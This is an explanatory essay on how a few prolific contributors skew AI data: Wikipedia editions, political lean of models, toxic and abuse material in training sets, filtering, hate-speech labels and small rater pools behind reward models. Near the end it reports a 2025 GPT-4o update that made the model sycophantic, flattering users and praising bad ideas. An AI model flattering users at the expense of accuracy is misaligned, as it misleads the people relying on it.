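A source that is small overall can still dominate one subject or language. Schneier on Security's *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* reports that Cicero wrote 10% of all surviving Latin, but his work contains 70% of the surviving uses of the word "republic".

In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that much of the Wikipedia in Scots, a close relative of English spoken in Scotland, was not really in Scots. An American teenager who did not speak the language had written more than 20,000 of its articles, over a third of the total. The teenager had started at age 12, and had often just replaced individual words in English sentences with ones from an online dictionary. There was no sign that the teenager meant to mislead anyone.

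Persistence was enough because a Wikipedia article stands until someone changes it. A bad article took minutes to write, but fixing it required a fluent speaker with spare time, and the edition had very few. Over seven years, errors accumulated faster than anyone corrected them. The teenager also became an administrator, a volunteer who can delete pages and block other users. After the discovery, volunteers deleted or rewrote many of the articles. The edition now has about 34,000 articles and three administrators.

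From at least 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators on the Croatian Wikipedia used such powers to slant articles towards the far right, including articles on Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War. They reversed the edits of people who objected and blocked many of them. As opponents left, the group's control became more secure, because the remaining editors chose the administrators. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, documented the takeover in a 2021 report, after the wider community had begun to remove those responsible.

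The Serbian Wikipedia was similar in size to the Croatian one and faced similar pressure, but largely avoided capture. For *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2024) interviewed members of both communities to find out why. They suggest that the Croatian edition was an attractive target, was slow to open its administration to newcomers, and relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules. Two cases cannot prove this explanation, but they suggest that the most persistent members of a small community don't inevitably take it over.

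Google's multilingual BERT, a language model from 2018, was trained on about 100 of the largest Wikipedias, including the Scots and Croatian editions. Olmo 3's developers picked out English pages with a fastText program that had learned to recognise 176 languages, including Scots, largely from Wikipedia articles. The program dates from 2017, when the teenager was still adding to the Scots edition. It may therefore recognise Scots inaccurately and sort some pages wrongly, though too few to change Olmo 3 much.

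That is evidence that models were exposed to these articles, but it does not show that any model writes worse Scots or repeats Croatian propaganda because of them. The risk is greatest for languages that have little other text online, and AI translation may be increasing it. Judah (2025) reports in *MIT Technology Review* that volunteers estimated 40% to 60% of the articles in four African-language Wikipedias were uncorrected machine translations. A model trained on those articles would learn from text that contains the translation software's errors.

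### Whether the skew reaches the answers

Filters and mixtures change which text a model learns from, but that need not change the opinions it expresses. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, looked for a match by giving nine models about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer, and compared it with the share of Americans who had chosen that answer. For a question with *N* ordered options, the agreement is

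$$A = 1 - \frac{D}{N-1}$$

where *D* is the smallest average number of steps that respondents would need to move along the scale to reproduce the model's answers. Suppose the public splits evenly across four options and the model always picks the first. Respondents would need to move 1.5 steps on average, so the agreement is 1 − 1.5/3, or 0.5.

None of the models matched the public well. On average, they differed from it about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models that had only been pretrained came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while those that OpenAI had trained further with human ratings came closer to liberal, well-educated and well-off people. One of these further-trained models put more than 99% of its probability on approval of Joe Biden, far above the share in any large group of Americans. The later training had apparently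 shifted the opinions and removed most of the disagreement. But the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

The models are now old, and a multiple-choice score may be a poor guide to how a model answers someone who asks for advice. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models often gave different answers when they could reply freely instead of picking an option, and that small changes in wording could also alter the result.

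Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and found most of them left of centre. Models that had only been through pretraining scored near the centre, but this is weak evidence that the lean comes later, because their answers were often incoherent and random answers would also average out near the centre. Rozado also showed that later training can shift a model's answers in a chosen direction. This took a modest amount of politically slanted text, far less than pretraining uses.

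Pretraining text can also shift a model's political leanings. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small models on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved towards the views in the text they were trained on. This is stronger evidence that training text causes the shift than a comparison of finished models would be, but text chosen for its politics is much more concentrated here than in a normal training set.

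The most direct evidence about a normal training set comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), which classified samples of the text used to train OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones, and the pretraining data contained much more political material than the data for later stages. On specific policy issues, the models' stances correlated strongly with the stances more common in the training data. The correlation does not show how much of the models' lean came from each stage. The study also counted documents rather than authors, so the left lean in the data could come from many writers or from a few prolific ones.

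## Hateful and illegal material in training sets, and what filtering does

Few people who post abuse, pornography or instructions for crime are thinking about AI models, but crawlers collect their pages along with everyone else's. A small share of accounts can produce a lot of this material, as on Reddit. Audits of training sets count pages, captions or images rather than authors, so they show how much harmful material there is but not how many people posted it.

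### Harmful pages in text collections

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb into three classes. Toxic pages promote a harm, topical pages discuss one without promoting it, and safe pages do neither. A page that romanticises suicide is toxic, for example, while an article on preventing it is topical.

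| Collection | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

C4 and FineWeb had already been filtered, yet FineWeb was almost as toxic as the raw crawl. It had less sexual content (0.9% of pages, compared with 2.2% in the crawl) but more pages that encouraged self-harm, most of which were about extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts. Both filtered sets had more topical pages than the crawl, partly because quality filters remove shopping sites and keep news.

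GPT-4o also made mistakes when tested on 491 pages that experts had labelled. Of the pages it flagged as toxic, 87% were toxic, and it found 79% of all the toxic pages. For hate and violence, it found only 61%.

Estimates of hate speech vary widely. Mendu and colleagues put toxic hate and violence at 0.2% of Common Crawl pages, or 1.4% if topical pages are included. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites a 2021 audit by Luccioni and Viviano that found hate speech on 2% to 6% of pages. The audits used different definitions and detection methods, so the gap is weak evidence of any change in the web.

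Both audits relied on samples, which can miss rare clusters of bad material. Altemir Marinas and colleagues instead built a searchable index of 1.5 terabytes of training text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German, and began indexing an English collection. When they searched part of the English text for "vaccines cause autism", the top results included pages supporting the claim and pages rejecting it. One page contained the question of whether vaccines cause autism and the answer "No". An index can find every page that contains a phrase, but someone still has to work out how the phrase is used on each page.

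### Hateful captions in LAION

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text. The nonprofit LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) built several open collections of such pairs from Common Crawl, using websites' descriptions of their images as captions. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared a collection of 400 million pairs with a later one of about 2 billion. They ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from the smaller set and 12.8 million from the larger, and counted captions that scored above 0.5 for being hateful, targeted at particular people or aggressive.

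The share of captions flagged rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, an increase of 15%. The paper's summary gives a more cautious figure of "nearly 12%", which compares the top of the first estimate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. The number of flagged captions grew from about 1.2 million to about 8 million, mostly because the second set was larger. At the old rate, it would have contained about 7 million.

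Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse. Their comparison does not isolate scale, however, because LAION had also loosened its rule for how closely a caption must match its image, a change they suggest as a possible cause. The classifier's definition of hate is also broad. It gave a score of 0.90 to a caption saying that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed American jobs.

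LAION gave each image a safety score based on the image alone. Among images that passed the recommended threshold, the classifier rated 0.24% of captions as probably hateful, compared with about 6% among images that failed. Some of the captions that passed described sexual violence against women, although the pictures were inoffensive. Filtering by image therefore removed the worst concentration of hateful captions, but checking the text as well would have caught more.

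### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

Developers used LAION-5B, LAION's largest collection, with more than 5 billion pairs, to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied abuse of online platforms, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a report by its chief technologist (Thiel, 2023). According to 404 Media, the report's search of LAION-5B found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

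Thiel combined image analysis with hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from an image, and child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for abuse images they have already identified. An investigator can compare hashes without looking at the pictures. But the lists cover only known images, so matching misses new ones, and LAION-5B may have contained more abuse images than Thiel found.

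The suspected images made up roughly one entry in 1.8 million. Even that rate is serious, though it might be negligible for hateful text, because possessing a single such image is a crime in many countries and its circulation harms the child again. LAION pointed out that its datasets contain only links to images, and that it had filtered them for illegal content before release. But anyone who downloaded the images to train a model would have had copies of whatever the filters missed.

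LAION withdrew the dataset at once. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024), after comparing the dataset's links and image hashes with lists from Stanford and from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported.

Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford wanted platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download, and anyone who had built other training sets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that one company, Runway ML, removed an old version only in the week of the dataset's re-release, eight months later. Nobody could remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

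### Word lists, classifiers and blocked sites

Most filters for harmful text use one or more of three methods. Each method can remove a harmless document (a false positive) or keep a harmful one (a false negative).

A developer using a word list like C4's discards every document that contains a listed term. This is fast and easy to check, but it ignores context. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested a list of hateful terms on web text in *What Are They Filtering Out?* and found that "married to" was among its five most frequent matches. Word lists also miss threats and insults phrased in ordinary words.

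A toxicity classifier scores text much as a quality classifier does, but it learns from examples that people have labelled toxic or acceptable. The developer then removes everything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also removes more harmless text. Classifiers can use context, but they learn the judgements of whoever labelled the examples, and different classifiers often flag different text. When Stranisci and Hardmeier tested classifiers on the same sentences, one flagged 459, another 2,155 and a third 2,649. The second flagged only 36% of the sentences that the third flagged.

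Source blocking filters pages by web address. The developer compiles a list of sites known for pornography, for example, and drops every page from them without reading the text. This suits sites devoted to one kind of material but works badly for a large forum, where blocking the whole site loses millions of ordinary conversations and allowing it lets the abuse in.

Human readers often disagree with the filters. Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because automated systems disagreed on them, so this is not the error rate for ordinary web text. The filters also missed some material, such as a sentence joking that missile attacks can be "a lot of fun".

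### Why rare harms are expensive to remove

Even a fairly accurate classifier removes mostly harmless text when harmful text is rare. Suppose 1% of documents are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of harmless documents. Out of 10,000 documents:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

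Only 90 of the 585 removed documents, or 15%, were harmful. This share is called precision. If $\pi$ is the harmful share of all documents, $r$ the share of harmful documents caught and $f$ the share of harmless documents wrongly flagged, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half of the removed documents to be harmful, $f$ would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. Precision measured on a test set can therefore be misleading. About a third of the expert-labelled pages that Mendu and colleagues used were toxic, far more than on the web, so the 87% precision they measured may not carry over to a whole crawl.

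The filter in the example still works, since only about 0.1% of what remains is harmful. Losing 5% of the harmless text would matter little if the losses were spread evenly. But if all 495 lost documents came from a community that had written 1,000 of the documents, that community would lose about half its text, even though the overall loss would still be only 5%. C4's word list disproportionately removed text in African American English.

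A second check can reduce the number of harmless documents removed. If another classifier reviewed the 585 flagged documents, caught 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, the two together would remove 81 harmful documents and about 50 harmless ones. They would also miss 19 harmful documents instead of 10.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind for text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. A word list first picked out documents with at least two suspicious terms, and a classifier then reviewed them. In the smaller, final part of their training data, the word list alone would have removed 9.4% of documents, and adding the classifier cut this to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

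### Training with and without toxic text

Whether filtering makes a model better depends on what the model is supposed to do. Filtering reduces how much harmful material a model sees in training, but it does not always have the effect a developer wants on the model's ability to identify such material or its tendency to produce it.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, reports an early controlled test of toxicity filters. The researchers trained language models on two large text collections, with and without the filters. Filtering made the models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognising it, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to use them for moderation.

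Quality filtering, by contrast, made models produce more toxic text, possibly because it raised the toxic share of the training data. Well-written text can still be hateful, so a quality filter may keep it. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested one such filter, trained on pages linked from Reddit, using sentences that named people. It removed 45% of all the sentences but only 31% of the toxic ones, so the toxic share of what remained rose by about a quarter.

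Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether better recognition could be put to use. They trained small language models on a fixed amount of text from C4, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, until these made up as much as 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives average toxicity on one of their tests, on a scale from 0 to 100:

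| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it before any correction, but less toxic after correction with every method tested. With steering, including 4chan data helped most when it made up about 10% of the training data.

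Steering shows why this might happen. A model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity, and steering pushes that activity away from the direction for toxicity while the model writes. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept *i* as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If $E_i$ is 0, a push along that direction leaves every other concept alone. If it is close to 1, the push disturbs at least one other concept almost as much. In a toy model, a rarely seen pattern started with a high overlap, which fell as the researchers added more examples of it. In the larger models, they found that toxicity was easier to pick out from internal activity after training on 4chan.

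Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering had little effect. On the test in the table, the 4chan model under weak steering was still less toxic than the C4 model under strong steering, but on a second test it was more toxic (20.1 against 13.3). The models were tiny by current standards and 4chan is an extreme source, so the 10% figure isn't a general guideline. It is also uncertain whether the 4chan model resists deliberate attacks better. With strong steering, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the C4 model, which is not a large gap for 200 prompts.

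### Unsafe images and dangerous knowledge

The best controlled evidence on exposure and imitation comes from image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on image sets with different proportions of unsafe images, a category that included violence, nudity and hate. They gave each trained version 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of them designed to produce unsafe pictures. With no unsafe training images, 16.6% of the results were unsafe. This rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and to 26.4% when 9.6% were. For ordinary prompts, about 1% of the results were unsafe regardless of the training set.

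The paper describes the rise from 1.2% unsafe images in the training set to 20.6% in the results as a 17-fold amplification. That is misleading, because most of those unsafe results would have appeared even without the unsafe training images. Removing those images from the training set lowered the unsafe share of results by four percentage points, with no measurable loss of image quality.

The proportion of unsafe results depended on the share of unsafe images in the training set, not their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of results were unsafe when the set had 8 million images, and 26.2% when it had 1 million. A group that posts a fixed amount of such material therefore has less effect if everyone else posts more.

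After the researchers removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe, 13.6% of the images the model generated were still unsafe. The model could apparently combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. Filtering reduced nudity and sexual content the most, probably because a model needs examples to draw them. It had no clear effect on hate and self-harm, perhaps because they depend more on context. Later training on a small set of entirely safe, attractive photographs undid much of the benefit, raising the cleanest model's rate of unsafe images from 16.6% to 25.3%.

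Filtering seems to work better against specialised knowledge, which a model cannot easily piece together from other text. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with and without the biology documents that their filters had flagged. The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous topics but just as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted learning the missing material, even after further training on 300 million tokens of it. But they could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt.

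These findings are compatible. Longpre, Li and Friedrich and their colleagues all found that more exposure led to more imitation in uncorrected models. Li and colleagues then used the model's better recognition to suppress the imitation, which Friedrich and colleagues did not do. Whether to filter therefore depends partly on who controls the finished model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a correction switched on. If it publishes the model for download, anyone can remove the correction and get the more toxic version back, whereas knowledge the model never learned is harder to restore.

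None of this justifies keeping child abuse images in training sets. Friedrich and colleagues note that they could not legally have trained on such material, and hash matching can detect known images without training a model on them.

The case for strictly filtering ordinary junk may weaken as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models, if trained for long enough, benefited from text that developers usually throw away. That result concerns what models can do, not how they behave. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) looked at behaviour and found that adding safety-related data at the start of pretraining, or a fifth of the way through, worked well in ordinary use. It also notes that most developers still rely on simple filters for web addresses and swear words, which remove little.

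Current filtering practice is still fairly basic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexual or other "not safe for work" content before training. The developers left filters aimed at individual harms for future work. They also trained a separate safety model and combined its behaviour with that of the main model.

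## Labels and preference ratings from a handful of people

A few people wrote most of the hateful tweets in a dataset widely used to train hate-speech classifiers. Waseem and Hovy published the dataset in 2016, with about 16,900 tweets, each labelled racist, sexist or neither. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, downloaded the tweets that were still online in May 2017 and counted how many each user had written. One user had written 1,927 of the 1,942 racist tweets. Of the 3,126 sexist tweets, one user had written 1,320 and another 964. Together, these three people wrote about 83% of the hateful tweets still online.

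The concentration came partly from how Waseem and Hovy looked for examples. Hate speech is so rare that a random sample of tweets would have contained very little of it, so they searched for a short list of slurs, hashtags and topics, and picked out some prolific users from the results. This produced many examples, but on few subjects. Most of the racist tweets attacked Islam, and about 14% of the sexist ones mentioned *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking contest.

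Even the labels depended partly on the author. Under one labelling rule, an ambiguous tweet on a relevant topic counted as hateful if its author had an offensive screen name, and the main author of the racist tweets had an anti-Islam screen name.

When Chaudhry and Lease (2020) tried to download the collection again for *You Are What You Tweet*, they could retrieve only six racist tweets.

### Learning the author instead of the offence

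A classifier learns whatever in the text predicts the label. If one person writes nearly all the racist examples, that person's favourite phrases, hashtags and targets predict the label very well. Nothing in the data separates that person's habits from the features of racist writing in general.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, calculated how well a program could score using only this shortcut. Their hypothetical program recognises just two people, the most prolific author of racist tweets and the most prolific author of sexist ones. It labels every tweet by the first as racist, every tweet by the second as sexist, and all others as harmless. It would score 87% without judging the content of any tweet.

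That score is an F1 score, which combines precision *P* with recall *R*, the share of hateful tweets that the classifier catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Researchers often calculate F1 separately for each label and average the results, which gives the macro F1.

Tenfold cross-validation, the usual test, does not expose the shortcut. Researchers shuffle the tweets into ten groups and test the classifier on each group in turn after training it on the other nine. The person who wrote 1,927 racist tweets would have about 193 in each group, so the classifier would train on about 1,734 of that person's tweets before being tested on the other 193.

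*On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* (2018) describes a way to prevent a model from improving its score by recognising authors. Researchers divide the users into ten groups and place each tweet in its author's group, so that no user appears in both the training data and the test data.

Arango and colleagues applied this test to two classifiers whose developers had reported F1 scores above 90%. The table gives the macro F1 at each stage of their work:

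| Test | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 93.1 | 94.5 |
| Original method with errors corrected | 73.1 | 79.6 |
| Authors separated | 43.9 | 34.9 |
| Authors separated, prolific users capped, new tweets added | 78.4 | 75.8 |

The first drop came from errors in how the two teams handled their test data, not from prolific authors. One team had used the test tweets when preparing the classifier's inputs. The other had duplicated hateful tweets before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets.

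Separating the authors caused most of the second drop, although the last two rows also use two labels (hateful or not) instead of three. The second classifier now caught only 3.5% of the hateful tweets, little better than labelling every tweet as not hateful.

For the last row, Arango and colleagues kept at most 250 tweets per user for each label, which reduced the collection from 14,949 tweets to 5,576. They then added hateful tweets from another collection, bringing the total to 7,006. Scores rose sharply, but the cap may not be the only reason. The added tweets came from hundreds of new authors. Because these tweets were all hateful, a classifier could also score higher just by recognising which collection a tweet came from.

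A third collection, of tweets about women and immigrants, is a better test because neither classifier had trained on any of it. Training on the new mixture, with its wider range of authors, raised the F1 for hateful tweets from about 21 to 53 for one classifier and 62 for the other, with fewer than half as many training examples. But both classifiers also raised more false alarms, and fewer than half of the tweets they flagged were hateful, so neither was a reliable detector. The macro F1 rose only from about 47 to 52 and 54.

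Chaudhry and Lease found a similar pattern. On what remained of the Waseem and Hovy data, the F1 for sexist tweets fell from 70.7 when they split the data by tweet to 37.8 when they split it by author. On another collection, in which 566 users had written 1,118 hateful tweets, the F1 for hate speech fell only from 33.6 to 31.0. Splitting by author matters most when a few people wrote most of the examples.

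A classifier can legitimately use information about a post's author, because social media companies can see what a user has posted before, and people who post hate speech often do it again. Chaudhry and Lease gave their classifier each author's 20 latest tweets, which raised the F1 for sexism from 70.7 to 81.9 when they split the data by tweet. For authors who were not in the training data, the F1 rose only from 37.8 to 40.8.

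Mishra, Yannakoudakis and colleagues (2019), in *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection*, also improved their scores by adding information about who followed whom. However, they did not keep authors separate between the training and test data, and only five people had written the racist tweets, so some of the gain may have come from recognising those five.

Hate speech detectors available in 2024 still did much worse on ordinary tweets than on research collections. For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022 and tested the detectors on them. Average precision, which summarises precision across all possible thresholds, was 9.4% on these tweets and 40% on academic collections. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because only about 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful and precision falls when the target is rare. The detectors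 also often mistook merely offensive tweets for hateful ones.

### When annotators write the examples

Paid workers both write and label the examples in some training sets. Suppose a worker has to write one true and one false statement about each picture, and usually makes the false one by adding "never". A model can learn to look for "never" and get that worker's examples right without understanding the pictures.

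Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for this problem in three collections. They trained the language model BERT on each collection twice, the second time adding a code to each example that identified the worker who had written it.

| Collection | Workers | Examples | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 84 | 5,457 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
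| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 132 | 11,096 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 380 | 402,517 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Knowing a worker's identity improved accuracy, even though it should have no bearing on the answer to a science question. The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance, but the gains on the other two datasets were statistically significant.

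BERT could also often identify an example's writer from the text alone. When Geva and colleagues trained it to recognise the five most productive workers in CommonsenseQA, it reached F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. It scored 0.8 for the worker who had written 24% of OpenBookQA. No score reached 0.5 on MNLI, where the work was spread more evenly.

Geva and colleagues then tested the model on workers who had written none of its training examples. On OpenBookQA, they held out five groups of five less productive workers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random test sets of the same size. In the other two collections, accuracy fell for about half of the groups, by as much as 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI, and rose for the rest. The test groups were small, so the individual figures are imprecise.

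Geva and colleagues tested whether some workers had simply written harder questions. They took the most productive workers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of that worker's test examples into the training data, keeping the amount of training data constant. If the questions were just hard, a few more examples should have made little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on the two smaller collections, which suggests that the model was learning the worker's habits, but it hardly changed on MNLI.

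### How comparisons train a reward model

Developers of AI assistants collect a different kind of label. After pretraining, they have the model write two or more answers to the same request and ask a person which is best. The recorded choices are called preference data, and developers use them to train a reward model, which scores any answer. They then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

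Most reward models rely on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If answers *A* and *B* have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers *A* is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With *M* comparisons, it minimises the average loss

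$$L = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log P(\text{chosen}_m \succ \text{rejected}_m)$$

The sum runs over comparisons, and the formula contains no term for the people who made them. If person *i* made $n_i$ of the comparisons, and $L_i$ is the average loss on those, the same quantity is

$$L = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{M}L_i$$

This is activity weighting, with comparisons in place of posts.

Suppose ten people compare a cautious style of answer with a blunt one. Two always prefer the cautious style and make 40 comparisons each. The other eight always prefer the blunt style and make five each. The cautious style wins 80 of the 120 comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(80/40), or about 0.69 points. If each person had equal weight, the blunt style would score higher by ln(8/2), or about 1.39 points.

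The next stage can exaggerate this lead. Developers usually train the assistant to earn a high reward while penalising it for drifting too far from the original model. If the strength of that penalty is $\beta$, the ideal result of training is

$$\text{new odds of } A \text{ over } B = \text{old odds} \times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

If the assistant originally wrote both styles equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, a lead of 0.69 points changes the odds to about 1,000 to 1. Two people's taste would then determine nearly every answer, although they were a fifth of the group and made only two thirds of the comparisons. Real training doesn't go this far, but the effect could help explain the near-certain approval of Joe Biden that Santurkar and colleagues found in one model.

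### The small workforces behind early assistants

The best-known figures on who supplied preference data come from 2021 and 2022. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions. OpenAI hired 56 contractors to demonstrate the task and compare answers, and five of them provided about half of the data. Kish's formula for effective sample size treats such uneven contributions as equivalent to equal contributions from at most 18 people.

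Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) report in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* that 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback for an assistant that Anthropic described in 2022. That is equivalent to at most about 31 people with equal weight, however many others took part. Anthropic had chosen which workers to keep mainly by how well they wrote in their conversations with the model. Its researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

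These companies had practical reasons for relying on a few people. The WebGPT contractors usually had a degree and had passed a paid trial. Each comparison took them about ten minutes, and OpenAI paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush. As with the Space Warps volunteers, the people who did the most work may have been unusually good at it.

But many of these comparisons had no correct answer. Two WebGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and when careful people disagree that often, the ratings depend partly on who is chosen to give them.

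OpenAI tested whether one group's preferences carried over to another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which about 40 contractors wrote and compared answers. OpenAI also hired a separate group who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers about as often as the original contractors did. However, both groups came from the same hiring companies, so the result is weak evidence about people in general.

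Such small workforces were typical. Kirk and colleagues reviewed 50 papers in which researchers used human feedback to shape language models, and found that most relied on fewer than 100 people. The raters were overwhelmingly English speakers in the United States, aged 25 to 34, with master's degrees. Only nine papers documented their workforce well. Kirk and colleagues recommend recruiting a wider range of people and attaching an anonymous code to each person's ratings. The codes would let other researchers measure how concentrated the ratings were and repeat tests like those of Geva and colleagues.

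### What volunteers changed

OpenAssistant tried to open this process to everyone. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages and prompts in 35 languages, written by more than 13,500 volunteers except for about 5% of the messages, which were synthetic. The volunteers also supplied 461,292 quality ratings and ranked competing answers by preference.

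The project rewarded people for doing more. They earned points for completing tasks, rose through levels and competed on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Many of the points for an answer depended on how other volunteers rated it, and people could lose points for spam, but someone who wrote many good answers would still outrank someone who wrote one.

A few "power users" supplied a large share of the data, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that the values and interests of the most engaged volunteers are probably overrepresented. The volunteers were also unlike the general public. The 270 people who answered a survey advertised on the project's chat server had a median age of 26, and 89% of them were men.

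The project limited each volunteer's influence over any single ranking. It asked several people to rank the same answers and combined their rankings with a voting method, so nobody could decide the order by submitting the same ranking repeatedly. But volunteers who ranked answers to more requests still influenced more rankings.

### Ratings in 2025 and 2026

AI has since taken over some of this human work. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, reports that developers now often add examples that models generate from written principles, but that human feedback "continues to play a central role" in training assistants.

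Companies behind the leading models generally do not publish how many people rated the models' answers or how the work was divided. The figures of five people and 20 people describe early assistants and may not apply to current ones. The developers of Olmo 3, who do publish their data, built many of their preference pairs without asking anyone to choose between answers. They assumed that a large model's answer was better than a small model's answer to the same request.

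Replacing human raters with AI doesn't necessarily spread influence more widely. If one model judges every pair of answers, its preferences carry as much weight as a whole workforce's did before. If that model follows written principles, the few people who wrote them can affect every comparison. This may be better than relying on the unstated tastes of 20 contractors, because outsiders can read and criticise the principles if the company publishes them.

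### What ordinary users reward

Companies can also learn from the people who use their assistants. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, many of which have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for rating answers. This removes the need to rely on a few contractors, but most people can ignore the buttons, so the ratings come only from those who choose to press them, when they feel like it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy, and users posted examples of it praising bad ideas and encouraging risky decisions.

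OpenAI explained in early May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, although some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

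Sharma and colleagues provide more systematic evidence that people can approve of answers that may harm them. They used an AI classifier to look for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which a user handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. They call this "disempowerment potential". Even the most common kind of severe case, involving false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they studied.

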